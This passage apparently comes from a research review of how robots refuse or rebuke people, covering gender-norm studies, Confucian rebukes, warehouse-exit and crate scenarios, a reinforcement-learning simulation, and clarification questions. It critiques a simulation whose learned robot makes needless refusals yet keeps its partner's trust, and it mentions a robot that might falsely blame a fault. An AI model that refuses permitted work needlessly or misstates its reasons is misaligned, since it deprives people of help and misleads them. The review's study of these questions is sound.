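Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, showed a video to 311 pupils, aged 10 to 15, recruited through a Swedish school. In it a Furhat robot called Sara, with a female face and voice, tells two students about robotics at a university. Sara says it would especially like to work with girls, since "the future is too important to be left to men". In the version for older pupils, the male student tells the robot to shut up, calls it an idiot and says that girls should be in the kitchen.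 Younger pupils heard a milder insult. Each pupil then saw one of three replies, given here in the older pupils' version:

- "I won't respond to that," which was one of Siri's stock answers to abuse at the time.
- "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!"

The robot in the video answers an insult rather than refusing a task, but the same question arises of whether a robot may tell a person off. Girls gave the reasoned reply the highest scores for expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill, and "I won't respond to that" the lowest. Boys' scores did not differ between replies. "Trustworthy" here meant just and moral, so the scores are weak evidence of whether anyone would rely on the robot to do a job.

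Among girls who saw the insulting reply, average interest in learning about robotics fell from 2.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 4. Winkle and colleagues suggest that the girls may have seen the robot as a kind of teacher and imagined it berating them too. Some girls loved the comeback, but Winkle (2021) writes in *Can Feminist Robots Challenge Our Biases?* that the overall feeling was that the robot had been too harsh, or had behaved more like a teenager than a teacher. One participant thought robots "should be more professional".

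Boys who saw the reasoned reply agreed slightly less afterwards that girls find computer science harder (1.41, down from 1.66). This is weak evidence that the reply reduced prejudice, because the analysis tested the change within each group of boys but did not compare the changes between groups.

In a 2022 follow-up, *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues showed the older pupils' video to 225 adults from universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan. They again found that viewers rated the robot as more credible when it gave a reason than when it declined to respond, with a Bayes factor of 7.9. This advantage did not seem to depend on the viewer's gender or country, since the data were 6 to 16 times as probable under models without those interactions. Viewers' opinions about women in computing did not change meaningfully.

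According to the paper's discussion, the reasoned reply also did better than the insult. The paper's analysis doesn't support that, because the comparisons between the insult and each of the other replies were inconclusive.

Winkle and colleagues also asked people to choose the best type of response from a list. The most popular choice in all three countries was empathy without an apology, such as telling the student that the robot understands why he might feel that way. No women in Sweden or the United States chose empathy with an apology, but in Japan about a quarter of the women and slightly more of the men did. The list didn't include reasoned replies, so the answers don't show whether people would have preferred them.

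Mott and colleagues' mostly North American raters had thought a formal apology the most appropriate way to refuse Riley. The two results are compatible because the apologies were for different things. The robot refusing Riley apologised for having to object, which made the refusal gentler without weakening it. A robot that apologises to someone who has just abused it is accepting blame for the abuse.

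### Designing for biased expectations

Designers who followed the 2020 findings would make robots refuse in a male voice and speak more sternly to men. The obvious objection is that this builds viewers' prejudice into the robots. If designers make female robots gentle because viewers dislike blunt women, people will meet more gentle female robots, and the expectation that women be gentle will seem more natural.

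The argument for going along with biased expectations is strongest when a refusal would prevent an injury. If a worker would heed a male voice about an overloaded crate and ignore a female one, a designer might reasonably choose the male voice and leave others to reform gender norms. But the 2020 experiment measured what onlookers thought of refusals on moral grounds. Nobody in it had to decide whether to back down, so it does not show that anybody would behave like this worker.

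Without such evidence, the case for adapting to bias is weak. The gender effects were mostly small and uncertain, while word choice had a large effect that a designer can use without stereotyping anyone. Speaking more harshly to men would also require the robot to guess each person's gender and treat people differently for the same request. The cross-cultural study suggests that a female robot can contradict a man and gain credibility, provided it gives a reason.

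That study had no male robot, though, so it can't show that a female robot does as well as a male one would. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a Furhat robot's apparent gender didn't affect people's first impressions of it, but did affect their impressions after they watched it challenge gender stereotypes. People may therefore still judge a female robot somewhat more harshly than a male one for speaking up. The same paper argues that designers could set out to break gender norms, whereas most have started from what users already expect.

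The claim that meek female robots reinforce prejudice is plausible but unproven. None of these experiments compared people's views of women before and after they spent time with a deferential robot. Experiments have tested whether an assertive female robot reduces prejudice, but the only support is one small change among Swedish boys that did not reappear in adults.

### Citing a rule or a role

Designers usually give a robot its gender for reasons unrelated to its work, but its role can give it grounds for refusing a command. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian robot ethics*, point out that most work on moral machines starts from Western theories built on rules or consequences. They propose starting instead from Confucian role ethics, in which a person's duties depend on their relationships. A parent, a friend and a ruler's minister have different duties, and being good largely means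 filling such roles well.

A robot asked to look in the absent student's wallet might cite a rule and say, "It is wrong to go through someone's belongings without permission." Or it might appeal to a role and say, "A good teammate wouldn't go through her things while she's out." The rule applies to everyone, while the role reminds the listener of a particular relationship and covers the robot as well as the student. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, expected role-based wording to make people reflect more, because it refers to the broken norm only indirectly and the listener has to work out what the norm is.

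Wen, Kim and colleagues, in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, tested the two kinds of wording on 119 people online. They counted how often "a", "an" and "the" appeared in pages of a book. A Nao robot on video then reminded them to do it carefully, and they counted again. The robot told half of them that they were "obligated to provide high quality data" if they accepted payment, and told the rest that "a good paid research participant helps researchers". Half of each group also had to answer questions in writing about what the robot had said and how convincing it was, spending at least three minutes on each.

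The wording made no apparent difference to accuracy. The data were about five times as probable if the two reminders worked equally well as if they didn't (Bayes factor 0.193). The writing exercise did matter (Bayes factor 34.8). People who did it made on average 3.6 fewer errors the second time, compared with 0.2 fewer for the others. The results didn't support the prediction about reflection either. People wrote more after the reminder about obligation, although those who heard about the good participant used more words about roles.

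In four earlier experiments with 316 people in total, Wen, Kim and colleagues found an advantage for role-based wording, but only when a questionnaire came between the robot's words and the next round of counting. They suspected that the questionnaire had made people stop and think, so the later study added a pause.

These results are hard to apply to refusals, because the robot was asking people to do a dull job well and nobody had asked it for anything improper. Every participant heard one of the two reminders, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reflecting on the robot's message from the effect of spending six minutes writing about the study. Still, it gives designers no reason to expect much from replacing an appeal to a rule with an appeal to a role. The formal apology that Mott and colleagues' raters liked best uses both, mentioning a duty and appealing to the team.

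### Whether a robot should blame people

Zhu and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes rebuke people in terms that openly blame them, even when this is impolite. On their reading of Confucius, a good friend is demanding, and keeping quiet to preserve a pleasant atmosphere lets a friend down. They argue that if a robot really is a teammate, it has the same duty to speak up.

The benefit is supposed to come through shame. The philosopher Mencius counted a sense of shame among the innate tendencies that can grow into virtue. A person who feels ashamed when a robot rebukes them has a chance to notice what kind of person the request was making them. Zhu and colleagues hope that people will eventually question their own conduct without needing a robot to prompt them.

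They attach conditions to rebuke. It should come before the person acts on a wish to do wrong, and a robot that refuses a command meets this condition. The robot should also expect its rebuke to do some good. Relationships matter too, since a son is poorly placed to rebuke his father, and people owe less moral concern to strangers than to those close to them. A hospital robot that follows this advice would refuse if a visitor it didn't know asked it to search a handbag, but it would have less reason to lecture him than someone it knew.

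Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, observes that much English-language philosophy and psychology treats shame as largely destructive, while Confucian philosophy and many East Asian communities link it with moral growth. Zhu and colleagues cite research that weakens their own argument. Kronrod and others (2012) found that blunt messages were more persuasive when people already agreed that an issue was important, and polite ones were more persuasive when they did not. Someone who asks a robot to look in a friend's wallet probably doesn't think doing so matters much, so a rebuke may be least likely to persuade the people who seem to need it most.

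The argument from friends to robots also has a gap. Friends earn the right to criticise by caring about each other over years and by taking criticism in return. A robot Riley met this morning has done neither. Zhu and colleagues have long-term companions in mind, such as robots in elder care, and they note that their argument requires people to see the robot as an agent. Plenty of research finds that people do, but they can see a robot as an agent without accepting it as a friend, and the right to blame comes from friendship.

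The experiments so far also don't show the promised benefit. The girls who watched Sara call a student an idiot lost interest in robotics, though Zhu and colleagues don't recommend crude insults. To test their proposal, researchers would have to see whether people whom a robot has rebuked make fewer improper requests later, when the robot isn't there.

### Authority, punishment and reporting

None of the experiments on gender or abuse measured perceived legitimacy directly.

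In the 2026 replication by Mott and colleagues, some participants brought up the robot's authority themselves when answering the open question. Sixteen asked whether the organisation gave it power over the workers. One wanted to know if it had "any kind of authority over the two people in the group", as a manager would. Seventeen were concerned about its ability to enforce norms, including how accountable it was and how it could hold others accountable. About 15 asked about its makers' values and biases, and about 20 asked about the data it collected and who would see it. One asked whether the robot would report bad behaviour to anyone or tell the absent teammate.

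These numbers don't measure how many people thought the robot had overstepped. The question prompted people to ask for context, so some may have asked about authority without objecting to the rebuke, and others may have objected strongly without asking about authority. The answers do show that some people can't judge a rebuke without knowing what authority the robot has. "Your request is unacceptable" means something different from a colleague than from whoever controls the wages, as the robot in Riley's story does.

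Mott and colleagues suggest that a harsher reply may itself imply that the robot has more power. If so, whether a reply is proportionate depends on the robot's position as well as on the request, and words that suit a teammate could sound like a threat from a supervisor's robot. An experiment could test this by keeping the words the same and telling some participants that the robot is a tool, others that it is a teammate, and others that it reports to management. Researchers would need to ask separately whether the robot was entitled to refuse, to rebuke and to report, because people may well grant it the right to refuse but not the other two.

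Reporting is perhaps the most serious of the three. To rebuke people reliably, a robot has to listen to them, recognise them and remember what they have done, and an employer can use this information for surveillance. A polite refusal would be little comfort to Riley, for example, if the manager then received a transcript of the request. Mott and colleagues therefore advise designers to address such risks before looking for the ideal wording, and to consider whether a robot should rebuke people at all. One participant cared less about how the robot phrased its replies than about giving employees "ample warning about who is monitoring its data".

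## Written scenarios and simulation on reasons and alternatives

A robot that refuses a command without rebuking anyone can give the cause of the refusal, argue that refusing is right, express concern, or offer to do something else. Researchers have compared these responses mainly through written scenarios.

### One refusal worded four ways

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a robot to put a pallet beside a stack, not realising that the spot is in front of an emergency exit. The robot could refuse in any of these ways:

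| Content | Example refusal |
|---|---|
| Cause | "I can't put it there. My map has that area marked off." |
| Moral reason | "I can't put it there. People need that door to escape a fire." |
| Concern | "I can't put it there. I'm worried about the people in this building." |
| Alternative | "I can't put it there, but I can put it on the other side of the stack." |

The reply about the map explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, and a worker who thinks the map is out of date may repeat the command. The reply about the fire is a justification. The worried reply, an empathic refusal, suggests that somebody could get hurt but doesn't explain how. The last reply is a constructive refusal because it includes an offer. It gets the pallet put away, but the worker still doesn't know about the exit and might push the next pallet in front of it by hand.

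When a robot refuses for the same reason that makes refusing right, stating that reason both explains and justifies the refusal. The Tufts robot did this when it kept hold of the knife because letting go was unsafe. If a language model gives a good moral reason that had no influence on its decision, the reason justifies the refusal but does not explain it.

Most refusals combine elements such as a reason and an alternative, as in "I can't block the fire exit, but I can put it on the other side." To find out which element people respond to, researchers have to change one and keep the rest the same, and few of the experiments do this.

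### Moral reasons and inability

Some requests are both wrong and beyond the robot's abilities, so the robot has to choose which reason to give. Hanson and colleagues tested which reasons people prefer, using videos of a Nao standing between two people, one of whom was asleep. The other person told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each of the 97 American viewers saw three of the nine possible requests. For each one, they watched the robot refuse in four ways and picked the refusal they preferred.

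| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen (of 291) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None ("I cannot do that") | 20 | 7% |
| It would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would probably or possibly fail | 13 | 4% |
| Both | 126 | 43% |

People chose a refusal that gave the moral reason 89% of the time. They chose one that cited only inability even less often than one that gave no reason. Neither the seriousness of the wrong nor the difficulty of the action made an apparent difference to their choices. For each, the data were more than 7,000 times as probable if it had no effect as if it had one.

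The wording of the inability excuse may have made viewers less likely to choose it. When the robot had to push the cup, it cited a 10% chance of failing to do so accurately. That is a weak reason to refuse, and it makes the robot sound willing to attack Gabby if its aim were better. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because inability alone also got 5 of 97 choices when the robot was certain to fail.

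Viewers disagreed about whether the robot should mention its inability as well as the moral reason. Some thought this would stop the person from asking again. One said people ought to know the robot throws badly in case they ask it to throw something away. Others found the robot's aim irrelevant to whether it should throw liquid on people. Hanson and colleagues warn that a robot that gives only the moral reason may seem capable of the act, while one that gives only its inability may seem to think the act is fine. They recommend that robots always include the moral reason and mention inability selectively.

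That is reasonable advice, though the experiment probably understates the value of telling people what a robot is unable to do. Hanson and colleagues had told viewers beforehand what the robot found difficult, so hearing it in a refusal gave them no new information. The viewers also watched four refusals in a row and then chose between them. Their choices show which refusal they liked best, but not whether they would trust a robot less if it left out the moral reason.

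### Whether a justification preserves trust

In a 2023 paper summarised by Hanson and colleagues, Bertram Malle, one of the psychologists behind the path model of blame, and Elizabeth Phillips studied robots that received instructions in moral dilemmas, where both acting and not acting may violate a norm. Robots that justified their decisions by a moral principle preserved people's trust and attracted less blame. Robots that correctly explained what caused their decisions, without appealing to a principle, did not get these benefits.

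This is the clearest support for justification over explanation, but it concerns dilemmas, where somebody can reasonably object whatever the robot does. The emergency exit is a much easier case, because the worker would probably withdraw the command after learning what was behind the pallet. The robot could say, "That spot is in front of an emergency exit." Stating this fact is enough of a justification because nearly everyone already accepts that exits should stay clear. The need to state a principle is greater when the person knows all the facts and still wants the act done, as with the student who wanted to look in the wallet.

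In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) report that Malle and Phillips also found that people's trust correlated with whether the robot's decision matched their own moral view. People who read about a refusal may well agree with it, but the person who gave the command is more likely to disagree. A justification that satisfies readers may therefore be less satisfying to the person it is addressed to.

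*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) also suggests that an explanation repairs trust less fully after a deliberate choice than after an error. Participants in the experiment ran into a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the hazard as an error restored every aspect of the partner's perceived trustworthiness, while explaining it as a choice restored only its perceived ability, not its perceived benevolence or integrity. The results were similar for human and robotic partners.

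The partner in that experiment had exposed people to danger, whereas a robot that refuses usually keeps them out of it. But a refusal is a choice, so it may raise the same questions about whose interests the robot serves. The result may tempt designers to have robots blame a fault, since people forgive faults more readily. But a robot that refused to search a handbag and blamed a jammed gripper would be lying, and the visitor could return with the same request after the supposed repair.

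Other research casts doubt on how much a robot's reasons matter. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* identifies five ways of explaining what a robot did: it was advancing itself, advancing others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. People then judged a robot that behaved in morally ambiguous ways and gave one of these explanations. The choice of explanation had no significant effect when people saw the robot on video. In person, it did not significantly affect trust, but people held the robot less responsible for some of its behaviour when it appealed to what was normal. People whose own way of explaining the behaviour differed from the robot's preferred to keep further away from it.

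These results don't necessarily contradict Malle and Phillips, who compared moral reasons with mere causes. All five accounts in this experiment gave the robot some kind of aim or standard, so it compared reasons with one another. Together, the studies suggest that a robot should say why its decision was right, but that designers needn't worry much about which acceptable reason it gives.

### A robot that would not block an emergency exit

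The example of the pallet and the emergency exit comes from an experiment by Briggs and Wasylyshyn of the US Naval Research Laboratory. They wanted to know whether people trust a robot more or less when it refuses a command that its user would not have given with full information. They call this behaviour "constructive disobedience" because the robot disobeys to follow a higher rule or the user's deeper intention. The term is easy to confuse with constructive refusal, but their robot gave a reason without offering an alternative.

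Sixty volunteers from two naval centres read about two warehouse robots, ALPHA-25 and BRAVO-11. Each robot said "Okay" to a harmless command and carried it out. A remote worker then told each robot to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One said "Okay" again and blocked the exit. The other apologised and said it couldn't, "because I would be violating safety regulations by blocking an emergency exit." The researchers varied which robot refused. Participants rated both robots on several established trust questionnaires, and the analysis covers the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks.

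| Measure | Scale | Obedient robot | Refusing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Intention to rely on it | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| Trust Perception Scale | 11 steps | 8.63 | 9.63 |
| "Trustworthy" | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

The refusing robot scored significantly higher on all five measures, which matters because trust questionnaires differ so much. The largest effect was on people's intention to rely on the robot, but the refusing robot's score of 4.38 was barely above the middle of that scale. People also wanted a good way to monitor its decisions just as much as they did for the robot that blocked the exit.

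Obedience had been expected to win on predictability, since a robot that always says "Okay" is easy to anticipate. Participants did rate the refusing robot as less predictable, by 0.76 steps on average, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn call this a "predictability penalty." The evidence for it is weak. The differences between people's ratings of the two robots had a standard deviation of 3.94, so if all 55 participants answered, the average difference divided by its standard error is

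$$\frac{0.76}{3.94/\sqrt{55}}\approx 1.4$$

A value of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. The penalty is a little more credible because Briggs and Wasylyshyn had found one in an earlier study with the same scenario. Participants also rated the refusing robot lower on following directions and performing exactly as instructed. These ratings accurately describe a robot that disobeyed, so a questionnaire that counts obedience towards trust will understate people's trust in a robot that refuses for good reason.

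The experiment doesn't establish what made people trust the refusing robot, because it kept the exit clear and also told the worker about the problem, while the other robot did neither. On the Trust Perception Scale, the refusing robot's biggest advantage was for providing appropriate information (4.16 steps), followed by providing feedback (2.69). A robot that said, "Okay, but this will block an emergency exit," before obeying might have gained some of the same trust, and one that kept the exit clear but said only "I can't do that" might have been trusted less. Testing both would separate the effect of refusing from the effect of explaining why.

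The robot also made no mistakes, since the exit was real, the regulation applied and it described both correctly. The participants had no pallet to move, and as naval employees they may care more than most people about safety regulations. The study is good evidence that people who know a refusal was correct prefer it to dangerous obedience. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite a similar result from Laakasuo and colleagues (2023), who found that people viewed care robots more favourably when the robots refused to give a patient medicine without consent.

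### Showing concern or offering an alternative

Kuzmenko and Shvai compared two kinds of refusal with obedience in ten written scenarios, set in places such as hospitals, laboratories and warehouses. In each one, somebody asked a robot to do something clearly risky. The 54 participants were mostly from Ukraine and had an average age of 22. Each of them read all ten scenarios, with one of three responses assigned at random to each scenario. For the overloaded crate, the responses and the average trust ratings across all the scenarios were:

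| Response | Crate example | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe obedience | The robot lifts the crate. | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | "I'm worried this is unsafe – it could harm me or others." | 6.11 |
| Constructive refusal | "I cannot lift this safely, but I can bring a dolly to move it." | 6.20 |

The gap of more than three points between obeying and refusing agrees with the naval study. The difference between the refusals is only 0.09. With 540 responses in all, or about 180 of each kind, chance alone would often produce a gap that small, even if people's ratings typically varied by just one point. Kuzmenko and Shvai describe constructive refusals as the most trustworthy, which is true of the averages, but the result gives designers no real reason to prefer offering an alternative over expressing concern.

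The study's main weakness for anyone choosing a robot's words is that nobody rated a plain refusal. If "No, I won't lift that" would also have scored about 6.1, then people approved of the robot for not lifting the crate, and neither the worry nor the offer of a dolly added anything. Both refusals also mention safety, so the ratings can't be used to separate the effects of the decision, the reason, and the worry or offer on people's trust.

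In *Beyond Justification*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) also discuss refusals that go further than the one in their exit scenario by adding "constructive elaborations," but they conclude only that these "may improve" how trustworthy people find the robot. Research on repairing trust after a robot misbehaves offers a loose parallel. In the online experiment reported in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), people did a task with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust and then tried to make up for it. Compensation was the most effective repair, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. Fetching a dolly after refusing to lift the crate is also practical help, but the refusal hasn't wronged anyone, so the robot has less to repair.

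Offering an alternative makes sense only if the person's aim is acceptable and the problem is how they want it done. The supervisor wants the crate moved, and the dolly achieves that. The student who asks about the wallet may have no aim that a robot should assist, and an eager offer of other help could make the request seem less serious than it was. The ten scenarios all involved physical risk, so this kind of case remains untested. The robot also has to be able to do what it offers, because if the supervisor agrees to the dolly and the robot can't find one, it has to refuse a second time.

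People may not believe a robot's expressions of concern. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied an implausible claim from a robot that was making an offer. They analysed the answers of 292 Americans who saw a picture of either a person or a Nao robot holding out a cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. The person or robot said the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. Participants found this much less plausible from the robot (2.75 out of 7) than from the person (5.45). The less plausible they found the story, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted whoever told it, and the less willing they were to eat the cookie.

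Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it, so distrust may have made the story seem less plausible, rather than the reverse. Participants decided about the cookie before they rated the story, and those who had turned it down may have looked for a reason to doubt it. Few refusals are as absurd as that story. "I'm worried this is unsafe" attributes a feeling to a robot, but people could easily read it as a figure of speech, and an average trust rating of 6.11 suggests that Kuzmenko and Shvai's participants didn't hold it against the robot. A cautious designer could have the robot say, "Somebody could get hurt," which expresses the same concern without claiming that the robot has feelings.

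Wester and colleagues found that chatbot users are less frustrated by denials that inform or redirect them, which gives some support to offering the dolly. The comparison is limited because a chatbot can often help with part of a request, such as by describing how locks work without explaining how to open a particular one. A robot told to block an emergency exit can't usefully block half of it, so it has to find a different action, which may carry its own risks. A chatbot user can also try another website within seconds of a refusal, while the warehouse worker still has a pallet in the way.

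PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports an experiment on chatbots that gave moral advice in either a warm or a competent tone. In the most serious scenarios, people attributed more moral agency and emotional capacity to the competent chatbot, especially when it recommended weighing up the consequences. Zhang, one of the researchers, suggested that warmth may help more when little is at stake. If the same applies to robots, "I'm worried" would suit a refusal about a wobbly stack of boxes better than one about a blocked fire exit. However, the experiment involved no refusals, and seeing a chatbot as a moral agent is different from trusting it.

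### Training a robot with a simulated partner

Kuzmenko and Shvai also wanted to know how a robot might learn when to refuse, which is the purpose of EED Gym, their simulation. At each step, the simulated partner gives the robot a command with some level of risk, *p*. The robot receives only an estimate of the risk:

$$\hat{p}=p+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here ε is random error, and σ is its typical size. The robot can obey, ask for clarification, propose an alternative without refusing, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with a neutral explanation, empathically or constructively. Asking for clarification halves σ, so the next estimate is more accurate.

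The program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Avoiding harm counts most, followed by progress on the task. There are smaller bonuses for explaining a refusal and for making it empathic or constructive, so a trained robot's fondness for these styles wouldn't be a discovery about people. Kuzmenko and Shvai compared the program with simple rules over 100 episodes:

| Result | Always obey | Refuse above a fixed risk | Adjust to the partner's trust and mood | Learned program |
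|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky commands that ended in harm | 70.2% | 25.8% | 25.9% | 0.5% |
| Refusals per episode | 0 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 19.2 |
| Share of refusals that were justified | – | 91% | 86% | 78% |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

The learned program prevented almost all harm, partly by refusing much more often. It averaged 19.2 refusals per episode, of which about 22% were unjustified. That is roughly four needless refusals per episode, compared with one for the fixed rule. Its partner still trusted it almost completely.

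The reason is the equation that generates the partner's trust:

$$\text{trust}_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,\text{trust}_t+\eta_{\text{safe}}I_{\text{safe}}-\eta_{\text{viol}}I_{\text{viol}}+\eta_{\text{expl}}I_{\text{expl}}$$

Each *I* is 1 if its event happened at that step and 0 if it didn't. Trust changes with safe outcomes (η_safe) and harmful ones (η_viol), fades by a fraction λ at every step, and rises by η_expl whenever the robot explains a refusal. An explanation raises trust even if the refusal was needless, and the equation has no penalty for refusing too much.

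Suppose a robot refuses every command, always explains itself, and gets no credit for safe outcomes. Trust settles at the level where the increase from explaining equals the amount that fades:

$$\text{trust}^{*}=\frac{\eta_{\text{expl}}}{\lambda}$$

With made-up values of 0.08 for η_expl and 0.1 for λ, this level is 0.8, so the partner would place a good deal of trust in a robot that never did any work. This is strange because the paper starts from the concern that too many refusals erode trust.

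Kuzmenko and Shvai report that explanatory refusals help sustain trust, but their equation guarantees this result by adding a bonus for explaining. The rules in the two middle columns of the table produce refusals about equally often and allow about the same amount of harm, yet trust is 0.42 under one and 0.26 under the other. The higher-scoring rule uses either empathic or constructive refusals, so the difference presumably reflects the bonus.

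The target for trust is also questionable. Kuzmenko and Shvai treat about 0.70 as a balanced level and penalise the program when trust is too far above or below it. They got this figure by converting the trust ratings from their scenarios to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging them. If the three responses had been equally common, the average rating would have been 5.05 out of 7, which converts to (5.05 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.68. The target therefore averages high trust in robots that refused a danger with low trust in robots that didn't, and it isn't the right amount of trust for either. The four learning methods overshot it, with average trust between 0.94 and 0.99 when tested with the kinds of partner they had trained with.

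The equation for the partner's mood has a similar gap. It subtracts a fixed amount after a plain refusal, and Kuzmenko and Shvai say they derived such amounts from the scenario ratings. But their participants never rated a plain refusal, so this amount can't have come from those ratings.

The formula for when to refuse appears to work backwards. The robot's threshold for refusing, τ, is

$$\tau=\tau_0+c_{\text{trust}}(1-\text{trust})+c_{\text{val}}(1-v)$$

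where τ₀ is a starting value of 0.5, *v* is how positive the partner's mood is, and the two *c* terms set how strongly trust and mood matter. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust raises τ and so makes refusal more likely. But their rule-based robots refuse when the estimated risk is *above* the threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer refusals. Take a value of 0.3 for *c*_trust and a partner in the best possible mood. If trust is 0.9, the threshold is 0.53, and the robot refuses a command with a risk of 0.6. If trust falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.74, and the robot obeys the same command. A robot would then take more risks with the people who trusted it least.

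Either the formula or the description must be wrong. If the program follows the printed formula, the mistake affects more than the rule-based robots, because the same threshold determines which refusals count as justified. A robot's score for refusal quality would then depend partly on how much its partner trusted it.

Some of the results depend less on these equations. Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the options to ask for clarification and to propose an alternative, then trained the program again. The share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of the robot's refusals that were justified with the share of commands warranting refusal that it refused, fell from 0.81 to 0.46 (1 is perfect). They conclude that these options are essential for legitimacy and for users' acceptance. But in the trust equation, asking or proposing an alternative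 does not itself raise trust, so courtesy can't explain the difference. More likely, the robot judged risks less accurately once it could no longer ask questions. If so, the result supports letting robots ask questions to improve their accuracy. Kuzmenko and Shvai did not also test removing explanations from the robot's refusals.

The researchers also tested the programs with unfamiliar partners, noisier risk estimates and other changes. Harm rose to between 8.3% and 11.4% of risky commands, and average trust fell to between 0.46 and 0.58. The version in which the researchers ruled out unsafe actions before the program chose had the least harm and the most trust, but it also refused the most, about 31 times per episode. Designers can reasonably conclude that ruling out dangerous actions in advance is safer than relying on a robot to learn to avoid them. The trust equation cannot show whether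 people would keep working with a robot that refused so often.

Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that their measures are stand-ins for real acceptance and cooperation, and they plan trials with hidden operators and physical robots. Those trials could usefully start by testing needless refusals. Briggs and Wasylyshyn suspect that a robot that misses some hazards and refuses some harmless commands could be trusted less than one that always obeys. In 2025 they were collecting data on robots that make both mistakes.

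## Experiments on robots that ask a question instead of refusing

In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, asking for clarification gave the robot a better estimate of the risk. A real person also gets an impression from the question of what the robot is willing to do. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, imagine somebody telling a robot to punch "the student" when there are two students, Alice and Bob. If the robot replies, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?", it sounds ready to punch one of them. When the person picks Alice, the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden, but it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

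### Why a robot asks before it checks

The robot asked too early because of the order in which DIARC used to handle commands. The program turned speech into text and text into logic, then worked out what the speaker wanted. It then looked for the person or object that each phrase referred to. The goal manager checked the act against the robot's list of forbidden actions only after every phrase had a single match. If "the student" matched two people, the program asked which one before checking whether the act was forbidden.

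This sequence is efficient, and it does no harm when the command is innocent. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) points out that asking "the red cup or the blue cup?" is usually less trouble than fetching the wrong cup.

A clarifying question doesn't commit a robot to carrying out the command. On Schlöder's account, a hearer who responds to a request for butter with "Salted or unsalted?" is still working out what the words refer to and hasn't yet agreed to fetch it. Jackson and Williams use Grice's theory of conversation to explain why people hear willingness anyway. Cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information that they need. A robot that would refuse to punch either student doesn't need to know which one was meant, so when it asks, listeners infer that it would punch at least one of them.

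### Two computers, in text and on video

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested whether people draw this inference and whether it affects their own moral judgement. They asked 47 Americans online to imagine a robot with "some rudimentary ethical training" in front of two important laboratory computers. Participants answered three questions on scales from 1 to 7. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the right. Afterward, they answered the same questions again.

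| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be permissible for the robot to destroy a computer? | 2.38 | 3.83 |
| Would the robot think it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 |
| Would the robot obey if you asked? | 4.15 | 5.17 |

The Bayes factor for each increase was above 1,000. People's own ratings rose by about a point and a half but stayed just below the middle of the scale, so on average they became less sure that the act was wrong but weren't convinced that it was fine. The ratings also varied more (the standard deviation rose from 1.85 to 2.38), which suggests that some people changed their minds a lot and others hardly at all.

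The experiment had no comparison group. People might have raised their ratings because any question from a robot has this effect, or because being asked the same thing twice suggested that their answer should change. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore ran a second text study with 60 people. About half imagined the same command to destroy the computer, and the rest imagined a command to inspect it. In both cases, the robot asked which computer the person meant. Ratings rose more in the "destroy" group, and the Bayes factors for this difference were 9,398 for the robot's presumed view and 107 for people's own views.

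In 2019 Jackson and Williams repeated the comparison with videos of Pepper. Viewers first saw a person ask whether a colleague's experiment was still running, and Pepper replied that it had been running all night on one of the computers, which showed that the computers mattered. In the next video, the person told Pepper to inspect "the computer" or, in another version, to knock it over. Pepper asked whether to do this to the left-hand computer or the right-hand one.

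The analysis covered 58 people, 29 in each group. Those who saw the "knock over" exchange shifted towards finding the act permissible by about one standard deviation more than the "inspect" group, a large effect. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain (95% credible interval about 0.5 to 1.6). The "knock over" group's ratings of the robot's view shifted by about the same amount. The Bayes factors were 310 for people's own view and 331 for the robot's.

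Participants in the text studies imagined giving the command themselves, while video viewers watched someone else give it. The improper exchange seemed to affect both groups about equally, since the data were roughly three times as probable if the format made no difference as if it did. Bystanders may therefore be affected as much as the person talking to the robot, though the studies also differed in medium (text or video) and in robot (unspecified or Pepper).

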